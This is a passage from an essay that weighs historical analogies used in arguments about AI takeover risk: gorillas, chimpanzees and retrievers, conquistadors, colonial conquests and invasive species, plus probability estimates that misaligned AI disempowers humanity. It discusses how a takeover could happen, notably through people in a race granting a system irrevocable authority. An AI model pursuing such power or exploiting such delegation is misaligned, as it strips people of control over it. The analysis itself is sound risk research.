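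This affects the forecast in two opposite ways. A newly built AI would not be in the position of the first humans, because it could learn from everything people have written. But people would have that knowledge too, along with factories, armies and power stations, whereas gorillas had nothing comparable when humans appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore add arguments that don't depend on apes, pointing out that an AI could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than a person and work without rest. These claims can be checked directly, and they support the conclusion better than the comparison does. Even so, according to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

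### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Four years after the exchange about smallpox, Barnett (2024), in *Against most AI risk analogies*, objected to the whole style of argument. One writer had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming and still tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee analogy shows misaligned AI is logically possible, but saw no reason to think chimpanzees a better guide than retrievers to what AI will be like. He wanted people to argue from the details of AI systems instead.

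Both animals leave out something that matters, as a table of four combinations shows.

| | People selected its behaviour | People did not select its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Less intelligent than people | golden retriever | chimpanzee |
| More intelligent than people | advanced AI (target) | no known case |

The example of dogs suggests that selective breeding can produce a loyal animal, and the example of chimpanzees suggests that an animal people haven't bred for loyalty can be dangerous. Neither example can show whether selection would still work on something more intelligent than the people doing it. The gorilla problem can't show this either, because gorillas never bred or trained humans.

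Barnett's own picture is that people will shape AIs to fill human roles, inspect them and choose the ones they trust, which he called a straightforward extension of existing trends. One reader replied that extrapolating a trend without an explicit model is also a kind of analogy, only less openly stated. The reply is fair, since every forecast assumes that something will carry over from the past. But Barnett's picture is at least about AI systems, so new evidence about them can prove it wrong.

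### From possible to likely

A single precedent can refute a claim that something never happens. Kokotajlo used the conquistadors mainly this way, against the claim that a group must begin with more power than everyone else combined to take over. Cortés later benefited from disease and allies, but he had neither when he landed, so his case still counts against the claim.

To estimate how often takeovers succeed, we need to count the failures too. In his report, Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that misaligned AI would disempower humanity once its pursuit of power had caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo thought this was too low and cited his three conquistador cases. These are a good reason not to put the figure near zero, but three successes picked from an unknown number of attempts can't show whether it should be 40% or 80%.

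Collecting more successes doesn't help with this. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a recent essay written with extensive help from AI, gives historical examples for thirteen ways that superintelligent AI could go wrong. Its section on takeover includes all three of Kokotajlo's conquests, as well as the Normans in England, the Manchus in China, the East India Company, the Bolsheviks, rabbits in Australia, and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him. Nearly all of these takeovers succeeded. The list omits General Kornilov, whose march on Petrograd failed two months before the Bolsheviks seized the city.

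The essay's stated aim is to show that fears about AI follow patterns that have already caused serious harm. Its examples support that claim but not its stronger ones, such as that a more capable newcomer "typically rebuilds the environment to suit its own ends".

The list is more useful as a source of mechanisms. The Manchus entered China in 1644 after a Ming general who wanted help against rebels let them through a pass in the Great Wall. The East India Company won control of Bengal after the commander of the local ruler's army changed sides at the battle of Plassey in 1757. Cortés fought the Aztecs with allies from Tlaxcala. These outsiders all gained power because insiders wanted to use them against a rival. This suggests looking for the same mechanism in AI, where people in a crisis or a race might give a system authority that they can't easily take back.

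Ecologists have estimated a success rate for one item on the list, introduced species. In 1996 Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed a rule of thumb that about one in ten species introduced to a new region establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, or one in a hundred overall. A later count of vertebrates introduced between Europe and North America found that about half succeeded at each step, or one in four overall. The rabbit example would be equally vivid at either rate, so its vividness doesn't help determine which is right.

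To apply either figure to AI, we have to decide what counts as an introduction. If every new model is an independent attempt with a 1% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the models are so alike that they would all succeed or all fail, the chance stays close to 1%. People might also learn from early failed attempts, as the Mapuche learned from Valdivia, which would lower the chance with each attempt.
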